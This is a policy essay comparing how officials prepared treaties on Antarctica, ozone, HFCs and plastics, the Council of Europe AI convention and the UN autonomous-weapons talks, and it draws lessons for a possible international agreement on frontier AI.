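To resemble Coreper, a body that includes the United States and China would need regular drafting sessions and a shared legal framework. The G20 and APEC have the drafting sessions but not the legal framework. Their officials prepare texts every year, and these can cover AI. In November 2025, APEC leaders, including those representing the United States and China, adopted an AI initiative for 2026–2030 with voluntary commitments. ASEAN has approved 2026 work plans on AI and security with both countries, according to DPEX Network, but they are outside partners and do not draft ASEAN's own rules.

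The World Trade Organization has binding rules and a standing body, the General Council, which does the work of the Ministerial Conference between sessions. Members also keep diplomats in Geneva. However, the organization's more than 160 members normally decide by consensus, and its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A powerful member can therefore weaken a shared legal framework by withdrawing its support.

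Civil aviation is a more encouraging case. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has 36 member states, including the United States and China, with representatives in Montreal. The council can adopt a technical standard by a two-thirds vote, and a state that can't comply must notify the organisation of how its own practice differs. The council adopts these standards under a 1944 treaty, so governments do not have to negotiate a new one whenever aircraft technology changes.

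Cooperation is easier in aviation because an airline gains little from flying into countries with incompatible safety rules, while a government might expect a large gain from ignoring a limit on frontier AI. Aviation shows that the two countries can keep a technical committee going, but it is weaker evidence that they would use one to restrain themselves in a race. Their official contacts on AI have been bilateral or in larger forums, and they have no standing committee with authority to draft a binding agreement.

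### What the founding rules leave out

A charter can establish a committee that does very little. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation has a standing committee of foreign secretaries, technical committees below it and a rule of unanimity. Its members include India and Pakistan, and its leaders have not held a summit since 2014. Someone who compared only charters might rank the association above the G7, which has no charter but holds a summit every year.

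The Council of Europe's rules of procedure deal mostly with the ministers, and only a few articles cover the Deputies. In practice, the Deputies conduct most of the ministers' business, which the rules permit but do not require.

Decision rules are also hard to interpret without knowing how people use them. In the Baltic Council of Ministers, a committee of senior officials from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decides by consensus, and any country can send an unresolved matter to a higher body. If countries rarely do so, the officials may be good at compromise, or they may be avoiding difficult subjects.

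CDNET's terms of reference gave little reason to expect that a minor procedural dispute over one observer would last almost two months. At its first meeting, the committee admitted 34 organisations as observers, but Türkiye objected to another, the International Network Against Cyber Hate. Members closed the matter on 16 April 2026, but the Netherlands had it reopened the next day. Members then failed to agree unanimously on whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, and postponed that decision until June.

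The rules are least informative about the officials. CDNET's terms of reference call for governments to send people "of the highest possible rank" in digital and AI policy. A government can comply by sending someone senior who has no authority to compromise or who knows little about frontier models. It can also replace that person before every meeting without leaving a vacancy on the committee.

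## Treaties on other subjects that officials prepared: Antarctica, ozone and plastics

American and Soviet diplomats helped draft the 1959 Antarctic Treaty in private meetings in Washington, while each side feared what the other might do in Antarctica. Their talks are the best evidence that rivals can share a pre-negotiation committee. Officials prepared the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals within a few years, but a UN committee negotiating a plastics treaty missed its 2024 deadline and still had no agreed text in February 2026.

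### Antarctica: from procedure to a draft treaty

In the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. In 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British explorers to make them leave.

In 1948 Chile proposed setting aside the question of territorial claims in Antarctica for five to ten years. Reynolds (1963), in *History of United States Policy in Antarctica*, recounts that American officials revised this proposal many times up to 1955 without result. The 1959 treaty kept the basic idea and froze all claims for as long as the treaty stays in force.

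The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, gave governments a reason to try again. Twelve countries did research in Antarctica under the programme and kept territorial claims out of it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) mentions secret American talks with the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand in October 1957. On 2 May 1958, the United States invited the other eleven countries to a treaty conference. The invitation, which also served as a mandate for the preparatory talks, proposed free scientific research, peaceful use only, and a freeze on claims without requiring any government to renounce its own.

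Most of the people who then met were diplomats at the twelve countries' embassies in Washington. New Zealand sent its chargé d'affaires, the embassy's second-in-command. Paul Daniels, an ambassador whom the US secretary of state had brought in as an adviser, led the US side. He had unusual freedom because he had written his own instructions, which the secretary then approved. Other delegates often waited for instructions that didn't come.

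Reynolds, who worked at the State Department, counted sixty meetings, and the surviving records roughly agree. Notes to Daniels's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959) date the 26th meeting to 11 November 1958 and the 46th to 13 May 1959. Gaston's *New Zealand and the Antarctic Treaty 1945 to 1961* (1996) dates the last regular meeting to 26 May but also cites a record of a "meeting 12" on 6 October. If the diplomats restarted their numbering after May, the two series add up to about sixty. They met more than once a week in the first five months and about every nine days over the following winter and spring.

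At first the Soviet Union would discuss only basic procedure, such as who should attend the conference. In July 1958 New Zealand's representative, G. D. L. White, suggested that the group write down some principles, with a comment explaining each, to help the conference. Nobody objected, and Gaston considers this the first real progress. It probably helped that White was asking for a background paper, which no government had to treat as a negotiation. On 11 November, about five months after the talks began, the United States submitted draft articles.

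Much of the bargaining took place outside the full group. Six of the twelve states (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and Chile) met separately on sensitive problems, and sometimes all the states except the Soviet Union met. In January 1959 the Soviet Union was still refusing to include an article on territorial claims. To argue for the article, the six chose New Zealand, a small state that could make the case without appearing to speak for the United States. They told it to explain to the Soviet side why the treaty needed the article and to present the reasons as its own.

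Accounts differ on when the Soviet Union changed its mind. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, credits a March 1959 meeting in Queensland between Australia's foreign minister and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. But Daniels noticed the first "thawing out" only on 28 April, and the treaty article was still unsettled when he had lunch at the Soviet embassy on 11 May. Moscow may have softened in March and taken some weeks to tell its embassy. After two more meetings with Soviet diplomats that week, Daniels thought the two countries disagreed only about how other states could join the treaty and how to settle disputes.

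The same bilateral talks made progress on inspection. The United States had proposed letting each state send two observers with other countries' expeditions. In April, Daniels and a Soviet diplomat agreed that they could drop this limit. The final treaty lets each of the twelve states appoint any number of observers, who have access to every station at any time.

New Zealand's prime minister, Walter Nash, wanted a more ambitious treaty and was prepared to give up his country's claim in favour of an international regime strongly linked to the United Nations. His officials worked for the freeze on claims instead, and the six had agreed never to use the word "internationalisation". The treaty followed the officials' approach. Hardly any other government supported Nash's idea, so although this looks like the principal-agent problem, his officials may simply have got the best terms available.

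### What the Antarctic conference still had to decide

A month before the conference, Daniels showed the six a list of 13 topics that the preparatory group had studied, according to a cable published by the National Archives of Australia (1959). He wanted everyone to agree to it informally, because asking for a formal recommendation might "lead to too many arguments". Chile's representative asked him to move claims higher on the list, admitting that his reason was purely psychological, since his foreign ministry might otherwise ask why they came so late.

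The public knew little about how far the work had gone. Ten days before the opening, the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference on Antarctica* reported that diplomats had drawn up ten principles. The diplomats also had draft articles, although delegates at first disputed their status. *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation to the Conference* (Phleger, 1959) records that the conference made the articles an official document on 16 October and divided the prepared topics between two committees.

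France reopened the article on territorial claims the same day. Its new draft left out a clause that the United States considered essential, which protected states that did not recognise other countries' claims. The final treaty kept that protection.

The conference also had to deal with an issue that the officials had not prepared. Argentina proposed banning nuclear explosions, and other southern states, including New Zealand, supported a ban. *Cold Calculations*, a history of this dispute, argues that no country opposed an atom-free zone in Antarctica more than the United States. The issue nearly prevented a treaty, but the final treaty banned nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste.

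States also disagreed about who could join. The Soviet Union wanted to let in any state, while the United States and Australia wanted to keep out the People's Republic of China. New Zealand drafted a compromise shortly before the conference, and it became the basis of the final clause, which lets any UN member join and others join by invitation. The People's Republic did not then hold China's UN seat, so it would have needed an invitation.

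All twelve states signed on 1 December 1959, 19 months after the American invitation. Governments had set up the diplomats' group for one text, but it became something close to a standing body. The diplomats continued to meet in Washington until the treaty entered into force in June 1961. Regular consultative meetings followed, and the third had nine preparatory meetings in Brussels, according to Myhre.

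### Which conditions held in Washington

Continuous contact was the only one of the three conditions that was clearly met. The diplomats lived in the same city and met often for more than a year. They had no common court or majority voting, and their governments disagreed about who owned the territory. The research programme had given them some shared working habits, but that is much less than shared law. Trust depended on alliances, as the separate meetings without the Soviet Union show.

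However, contact may not explain the result. Beck's *Fifty years on* points to better relations between Washington and Moscow in 1959, including progress in nuclear talks and Nikita Khrushchev's visit to the United States that September. Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations deteriorated. The same committee might have failed if it had started a year later.

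Beck also argues that governments mainly wanted to stop their rivals from using Antarctica for military purposes and had little wish to do so themselves, so they gave up relatively little by accepting a ban. John Heap, who spent nearly thirty years on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office, wrote that the parties gained little from the treaty but feared what they would lose without it. Frontier AI is different because governments want to use it themselves as well as deny it to rivals.

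### Ozone: workshops before formal bargaining

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans and refrigerators, damage the layer of ozone that absorbs ultraviolet radiation. In 1981 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a working group of legal and technical experts representing governments to draft a treaty. Their work led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed states to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

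The officials had tried and failed to agree on limits for CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans, which several of them had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and its factories had spare capacity. Each side therefore proposed a rule that would require it to change little.

Governments at the Vienna conference asked UNEP to organise a workshop and then restart negotiations, with the aim of adopting a protocol in 1987. The workshop met twice in 1986. In Rome in May, participants examined countries' production and use of CFCs. In Leesburg, Virginia, in September, they compared ways to control CFCs. Officials, scientists, companies and environmental groups could discuss the effects of each proposal without having to agree on any wording. These meetings resembled the informal workshops that Pantev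 recommends.

The formal working group held only three sessions, between December 1986 and April 1987. The United States first proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community wanted little more than a cap. At the April session, UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, took the heads of the main delegations into a small closed group. The group made progress on a freeze followed by scheduled cuts, but several of the numbers and dates were still unsettled when delegates with authority to sign met in Montreal in September.

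In Montreal, governments agreed to halve CFC consumption from its 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. They also made concessions to particular states. European Community members could meet their consumption limits jointly, the Soviet Union could count factories it was already building, and developing countries got ten extra years. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed on 16 September 1987.

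The three conditions held only in part. The Vienna Convention gave the officials common definitions and a procedure for adding protocols, but it did not enter into force until 1988 and had no court that could compel states to comply. Delegations travelled to sessions, though some negotiators had known each other since the early 1980s. Trust was limited, and some Europeans suspected that American companies supported controls because they already had substitutes to sell.

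Industry's position changed while officials were preparing the text. In September 1986, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, began to support international limits. The American government could then press for cuts without fighting its main producer. This change may have mattered as much as the workshops.

The Montreal Protocol also made later changes easier. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a large enough majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers, and the new limits bind every party without another ratification. Governments have always reached consensus on these adjustments. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which each state must ratify.

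### The HFC amendment: seven years from draft to adoption

Companies replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2009 the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment to the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs. The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own proposal later that year. Both proposals included draft treaty text, and governments could discuss them in the Open-Ended Working Group, a standing body of officials that prepares the annual meetings of the protocol's parties.

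For years, India, China and several Gulf states resisted formal negotiations on these drafts. They argued that HFCs belonged under the UN climate convention because HFCs do not deplete ozone. This argument about the committee's mandate also protected these governments from a costly rule. Many worried about the price of alternatives and about air conditioning in very hot climates.

The main political change came from outside the committee, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in June 2013 that the United States and China would work together to reduce HFCs. By 2015, the parties had four proposals, including one from India. They agreed in Dubai that November to negotiate an amendment during 2016, and adopted it in Kigali on 15 October that year after several more meetings of officials.

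The final text differed from the 2009 drafts. Wealthy countries had to begin cutting HFCs in 2019. Most developing countries, including China, had to freeze consumption in 2024, while India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states had until 2028. Officials could not adopt an old draft unchanged because they still had to work out when each country would act and who would pay.

Even so, years of earlier technical studies and an existing fund for developing countries helped governments finish negotiating less than a year after they agreed in Dubai to start. This gives some support to the ready-made AI treaties that Wilkinson and colleagues propose, but the HFC proposals were pending for seven years, and the committee could not have known in 2009 when the opportunity would come.

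### Plastics: a broad mandate and a disputed voting rule

In March 2022, governments at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi called for a legally binding treaty on plastic pollution. They asked UNEP to convene an intergovernmental negotiating committee, which would aim to finish by the end of 2024. The mandate covered the "full life cycle" of plastic. Some governments took this to include limits on production, while others wanted a treaty mainly about waste.

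A preparatory group met in Dakar that spring to work on the rules of procedure but did not settle how the committee would vote. The draft rules called for consensus and, if every effort to reach it failed, let a two-thirds majority decide matters of substance. At the committee's second session, in Paris in 2023, several states, including Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and Brazil, objected to allowing a vote. Delegates spent about two of the five days on the dispute and ended it with a statement that they did not agree on the rule.

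The committee then worked as though it needed consensus, so a few states could block the text, as has also happened in the talks on autonomous weapons. The states that opposed voting included large producers of oil and petrochemicals, which could expect to lose a vote on production limits. Better procedure would have saved time in Paris, but these states would still have had a reason to object.

In September 2023, UNEP published a zero draft of the plastics treaty, about 30 pages long, that listed options for the main provisions. Delegations added their own wording, and after the fourth session, in Ottawa in April 2024, the text had more than 3,000 pairs of brackets. The chair, Ecuador's Luis Vayas Valdivieso, wrote a much shorter paper for the session in Busan that November. The Busan session ended without a treaty, and the 22-page text it produced still had about 370 pairs of brackets.

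At the next session, in Geneva in August 2025, delegates added so much wording that the number of brackets rose to nearly 1,500. To try to reach agreement, the chair proposed a new draft that had no limits on production. Many governments rejected it as too weak, and some oil-producing states objected to other parts. A revised draft also lacked enough support, and the session ended without agreement. A chair can remove brackets by leaving out the disputed subject, but the states that care about that subject will oppose the whole text.

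Vayas resigned later that year. On 7 February 2026, the committee held a one-day session in Geneva and elected Julio Cordano of Chile as chair. Delegates did not negotiate the treaty at that session, so the main disputes from the August meeting remained unresolved.

### Comparing the negotiations

| | Antarctica | Montreal Protocol | HFC amendment | Plastics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepared the text | Diplomats from 12 states, most of them resident in Washington | Legal and technical experts from a few dozen states | Officials from the protocol's parties | Officials from about 180 states |
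| Mandate | Peaceful use, free research and frozen claims | A protocol limiting CFCs by 1987 | Disputed until 2015 | A treaty on the full life cycle of plastic by the end of 2024 |
| Preparatory meetings | About 60, 1958–59 | Two workshops and three formal sessions, 1986–87 | At least yearly, 2009–16 | Six negotiating sessions, 2022–25 |
| Settled in advance | Most articles | The outline of the cuts | Technical options and several drafts | Little on production or finance |
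| Trust | Mostly among allies | Limited | Mixed, after decades of cooperation | Low on the main disputes |
| Shared law | Very little | A new framework convention | An established treaty with its own fund | No existing treaty covering all of plastic |
| Continuous contact | Strong | Moderate | Moderate, in a standing body | Weak between sessions |
| Result | Treaty in 19 months | Protocol in 30 months | Amendment in seven years | No treaty by February 2026 |

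Antarctic delegates had far more chances to talk to each of their counterparts than plastics delegates did. The Antarctic group had only twelve states and met more often than the plastics committee, which had 41 scheduled days of negotiation across its first six sessions, with gaps of several months between sessions. A plastics delegate also had to deal with about 180 governments, many of which worked through regional groups.

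These differences fit the theory that continuous contact helps officials draft agreements, but they also fit other explanations. The plastics committee had many more members, a wider subject, and more states that would lose money from a strong agreement. The Antarctic diplomats met often partly because their governments already wanted a treaty. We cannot separate these causes with so few cases, especially since each success had other advantages.

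The cases are more useful for testing claims that a condition is always necessary. In Washington, officials produced a common draft with little trust between the two main rivals and almost no shared law. The Montreal Protocol shows that officials don't have to live in the same city. The proposal for the HFC amendment was stuck for years despite a standing body and an established treaty. We can't tell from these cases how often such committees succeed, because people tend to forget the talks that produced nothing.

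In their preparatory talks, the Antarctic diplomats built up a text as they found points of agreement. The ozone workshops helped governments understand the options before they had fixed positions. In the plastics talks, delegates began adding text while they still disagreed about the treaty's purpose, and the draft mostly recorded that disagreement. Officials can start to explore frontier AI before they agree on what the problem is, but a committee would probably do better to settle which risks an agreement covers before it asks every state for wording.

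### Where AI differs

Wilkinson and colleagues note that companies increasingly control the computing power, the frontier models and the direction of research. Officials would therefore depend on companies for much of what they know. Governments agreed to limit CFCs even though private companies made them, so private ownership alone does not prevent a treaty. But CFC producers could stay in business by selling substitutes. A limit on training frontier models might leave AI developers with no comparable product to sell, so it is harder to imagine them changing their position as DuPont did.

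The negotiators on Antarctica had almost no industry to consult, and they left mining out of the treaty. An AI committee could not set commercial interests aside this way, because AI companies are developing the technology that the agreement would restrict.

The Antarctic Treaty took 19 months from invitation to signature and another 19 to enter into force, and little changed on the continent in that time that made the draft obsolete. AI developers can release several new models in the same period, so a threshold based on today's training methods might miss the most important models by the time states ratify it. The Montreal Protocol lets governments tighten existing limits without a new ratification, and a similar system would help with AI. It would help less if developers found a new method that the original treaty did not cover, because governments would then need a full amendment, as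 they did to add HFCs to the Protocol.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments rarely create lasting international rules through foresight alone and usually act after a serious failure. The Antarctic and ozone treaties only partly fit this view. Governments signed the Antarctic treaty after shots and naval displays there, but before a major conflict. They agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. In both cases governments had time to act on a warning, and they may have less time with AI.

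Compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to verify than compliance with the Antarctic Treaty. An Antarctic station is hard to hide for long, and inspectors can visit it. A large AI training run also needs buildings, chips and electricity, but inspectors who find a data centre still have to learn what its computers are doing, because developers could use the same equipment for permitted or prohibited work. The evidence may include model weights and training methods that companies and governments want to keep secret.

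Scientists can check countries' reports on CFCs against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The delay of about six years in detecting the rise slowed the recovery of the ozone layer but did not prevent it. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, a follower that trains in secret can catch up with the leader in 12 months or less, which is much less time than it took to detect the rise in CFC-11.

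## Two AI negotiations prepared by officials: the Council of Europe treaty and autonomous weapons

National officials have prepared two long negotiations on AI, with different results. Committees of the Council of Europe, the 46-state human rights organisation, spent four and a half years preparing the first binding international treaty on AI, which ministers adopted in May 2024. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, began in 2014, and in November 2026 the governments taking part still could not agree to "negotiate".

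### The feasibility stage

The Council of Europe split the work on its AI treaty between two temporary committees. From 2019 to 2021, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) studied whether a treaty was feasible. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), wrote the text from 2022 to 2024. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) traces both committees through documents and seven interviews. The interviewees included two members of the bureau that steered the CAI's work, a government participant and a representative of the European Commission.

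In December 2020, CAHAI published a study that considered a new binding convention, a non-binding text, and changes to existing treaties, and recommended the new convention. A consultation in spring 2021 drew 260 responses and showed broad support for a binding text. Respondents disagreed about whether the treaty should regulate companies directly and how strong its monitoring should be. CAHAI finished in December 2021 with a report on possible elements of a treaty, and the final text developed from that report.

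Like the ozone workshops of 1986, this stage let governments examine the options before anyone asked them to accept wording. It also exposed the main dispute, over companies, early. But officials still had not resolved it in early 2024, despite almost three years' notice. The opposing positions came from domestic law and politics in Washington and Brussels, which a committee in Strasbourg could not change.

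The CAI took over in January 2022. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* quotes its instructions to "establish an international negotiation process" and develop a legal framework on AI. In June 2022, the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, told the CAI to negotiate a binding agreement. The officials therefore did not have to argue over whether they were writing a treaty, the question that later took up most of the weapons conference.

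### Votes and influence in the CAI

All 46 member states had a seat and a vote in the CAI. Russia had neither, because its invasion of Ukraine had led the Council of Europe to expel it on 16 March 2022, less than three weeks before the CAI first met. Non-member states such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part as observers and could not vote.

The members' votes had limited weight. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), an ad hoc committee like the CAI votes only on procedure. On substance, it makes a unanimous recommendation or, if that is impossible, a majority recommendation that records the dissenting opinions. The Committee of Ministers then decides, and can adopt a treaty's text by a two-thirds majority.

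A single reluctant member therefore could not block the treaty. Yet according to Hoxtell, the two most powerful participants were the United States, which had no vote, and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's member states. Most other governments wanted a treaty that the United States would sign, so American officials could change the text by making clear what they would not sign.

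The Commission's influence came partly from the votes of the 27 EU states, all of which belong to the Council of Europe. If all 46 members vote, a two-thirds majority takes 31 votes, so the EU states could block a text together but could not adopt one alone.

### The Commission's delay

When the CAI first met in April 2022, the European Commission had no mandate to negotiate. The EU was still writing its AI Act, and the Commission did not want to accept treaty language that might conflict with it. Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until the EU's member states gave them a mandate that November. A civil society representative and the Commission representative both told Hoxtell that the delay was deliberate, and the Commission representative had little reason to invent this.

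The committee's meeting schedule is consistent with their account. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page lists two plenary meetings in 2022 and eight between January 2023 and March 2024. In February 2023 the negotiators still planned to finish by September, according to a Council of Europe meeting report (2023). They finished in March 2024, in the same week that the European Parliament approved the AI Act.

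The delay caused friction with other delegations. But without a mandate, the Commission could not have made reliable concessions, and the EU states might have rejected whatever it agreed to, so the other governments would probably have had to wait for the EU at some point anyway.

The CAI's ten plenaries up to March 2024 took 33 days, while the UN plastics committee failed to agree in 41 scheduled days. The CAI's drafters also met online between plenaries, so its total meeting time was higher. Even so, meeting time alone is unlikely to explain why only the CAI produced a treaty.

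### The closed drafting group

In September 2022 the United States proposed that a group made up only of potential parties should draft the treaty, according to the business association ICC (2023). The European Commission at first preferred an open process, but accepted the proposal after several EU states sided with the United States and the United Kingdom. Governments said a closed group would work faster. They also wanted to speak more candidly, because earlier positions had leaked.

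The 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry could still attend plenaries and comment on drafts. The drafting group and the plenary took turns working on the text. According to a Council of Europe list of decisions, in mid-2023 the drafting group was due to finish its first reading of six chapters, using proposals from the plenary and written comments. In October the CAI asked its chair and secretariat to turn the latest comments into proposals. The Council of Europe then set aside two days in December for the drafting group and the next two for the plenary.

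According to the Council of Europe, the December meeting was supposed to produce a draft written by the CAI itself, "not the Chair and Secretariat". That draft would be the basis for the third reading, which was to end on 14 March 2024. Whoever writes the draft has an advantage, so this reduced the chair's influence over the last round. It may also have made it harder for delegations to dismiss the text as somebody else's.

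Outsiders saw a revised zero draft in February 2023 and a consolidated draft that July, but the drafting group's documents were classified. Civil society groups had little time to comment and often repeated their points in plenary to make sure governments noticed them. These groups did win a requirement to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hoxtell argues that excluding them from the drafting went against the CAI's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society.

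Companies objected less. They had realised early on that the treaty would put few new duties on them, and their attendance fell considerably after the July draft.

### Depth traded for breadth

The treaty's full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Parties must apply their existing commitments to AI, give people a way to challenge decisions made with it, and assess its risks. The treaty creates no new rights. The negotiators chose general duties over more precise ones so that more states could accept them.

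One of the sharpest disputes was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover them by default and let states opt out. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted it to cover them only if a state opted in. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so American negotiators could promise only what the government already had the power to do. That included regulating companies that work for public agencies, which the treaty covers.

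For all other companies, each party must address the risks either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do. Hoxtell calls this clause an opt-in, while Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, calls it an opt-out. Neither label fits perfectly, because every party has to make a choice.

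In the declarations so far, Norway said it would apply the treaty's obligations to companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply them through the AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The compromise therefore changed little within the EU, since the AI Act would bind companies there whatever the treaty said.

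On national security, the two sides swapped positions. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, according to people Hoxtell interviewed. One reason was that China could then join only if it accepted limits on its security services. But EU states regard security as their own responsibility and gave the Commission no mandate to discuss it. The treaty exempts national security activities, with a reminder that governments must still respect international law.

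Each side's domestic limits narrowed the treaty in a different way. The American position made the full obligations optional for most companies, and the EU's position excluded national security. The obligations that remained compulsory for everyone mainly covered the civilian use of AI by public authorities and their contractors. This is a general problem for pre-negotiation committees, because if every government can exclude what its officials have no authority to discuss, the common text may be much narrower than any one government wanted.

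### Signed by 21, ratified by one

Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, two months after the CAI finished, and it opened for signature on 5 September. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU had ratified a month earlier, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

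By late October 2026, only the EU had ratified the treaty, and it was not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately. Unless one does, the three must come from the 15 signatories that belong to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

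In April 2026, Moldova, Canada and Israel reported that they were working to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe. If all three ratified, there would be four ratifications, only one of them by a Council of Europe member state.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, suggests two reasons for the delay. Governments get credit as soon as they sign, while ratification may require a vote in parliament, legal checks and new national rules. They may also be wary of the conference of the parties that entry into force would create, which would interpret the treaty and monitor how states apply it.

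The United States signed the treaty in September 2024, but Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. The other governments had weakened the treaty's rules on companies largely to get the United States to join. This concession still had some benefit, since Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted the same flexibility and also signed. But drafting took so long that the Biden administration had less than five months left in office when it signed.

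The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. Its successor, the digital committee CDNET, promotes ratification until the treaty enters into force. CDNET elected the CAI's last chair and vice-chair to the same posts. The vice-chair, Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, had chaired the treaty negotiations. The Council of Europe has therefore had something close to a standing body on AI since 2019, although it has twice had to renew that body under a new name.

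### Autonomous weapons: the expert talks from 2014 to 2026

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, decide by consensus. This rule can prevent agreement, but in 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely.

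The parties began discussing autonomous weapons at a four-day informal meeting in May 2014 and held two more in 2015 and 2016. None of these meetings had to produce a treaty text. In December 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts. Its first session, planned for August 2017, did not take place because states had not paid their contributions, and the group first met that November.

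By 2019 the experts had agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles did not cover which weapons states should ban. At the 2021 review conference, many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but they could not get consensus, so the experts kept talking. In March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia objected to the group's agenda, so delegates had to meet informally.

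In November 2023 the parties gave the group a firmer mandate, telling it to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Officials could now draft text, but a government could take part without accepting that the result would be a treaty. Support for new rules was wide outside the CCW. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons.

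On 5 September 2026 the expert group, chaired by the Netherlands, agreed by consensus on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced an agreement among 128 states. That figure is the number of parties to the convention, so it does not show how many governments favoured the text.

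The campaign group Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text before its adoption. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, a critic of the CCW process, describes the September report as heavily watered down. The article comes from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so its judgements are not neutral, but it contains the most detailed account of what happened next.

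### The November 2026 review conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it launch negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, which threw the conference into disarray.

A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 nevertheless won the support of a clear majority early in the week. About a dozen states supported a deadline of one year. But a majority could not adopt anything, and its proposal became weaker with almost every new draft, as Løvold recounts:

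| Time | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments", with all these words in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
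| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The head of its delegation is said to have told others that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. The other delegations could not easily check whether this was true. It may have been a tactic, since a delegate who cannot compromise leaves the others to make the concessions.

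The final mandate gives states until 2028 to develop an instrument. They can still make it a binding protocol, but only if they reach consensus again.

It was slightly stronger than the mandate of 2023. States are now supposed to work on an instrument, whereas the experts previously worked on elements of one. The verb may matter less than the argument over it suggests. The CAI's instructions also used "elaborate", and it produced a treaty. The difference was that the Committee of Ministers had told the CAI to make the text binding and could adopt the result over an objection.

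### Comparing the two negotiations

| | Council of Europe treaty | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 46 member states, the EU and invited observers, including the United States | Parties to a 128-member convention, including the United States, Russia and China |
| Like-mindedness | Shared commitments on human rights, with disputes about scope | Military rivals who disagree about whether they need new law |
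| Decision rule | Officials seek unanimity, but ministers can adopt a treaty by two-thirds | Consensus at every stage |
| Mandate | A binding treaty, from June 2022 | Discussion from 2014, elements of an instrument from 2023, an instrument from 2026 |
| Link to political decision | Ministers adopted the text two months after officials finished | Experts report to a conference with the same members and the same consensus rule |
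| Result | Adopted in 2024, not yet in force | No treaty text, with a new date of 2028 |

The two cases differ in all these ways at once, so we can't say which difference decided the outcome. Broad agreement about human rights did not produce strict rules at the Council of Europe, where governments made the full obligations optional for most companies and left national security out of the treaty. Javadi concluded in 2024 that talks at the UN, where governments are more varied, would be even harder.

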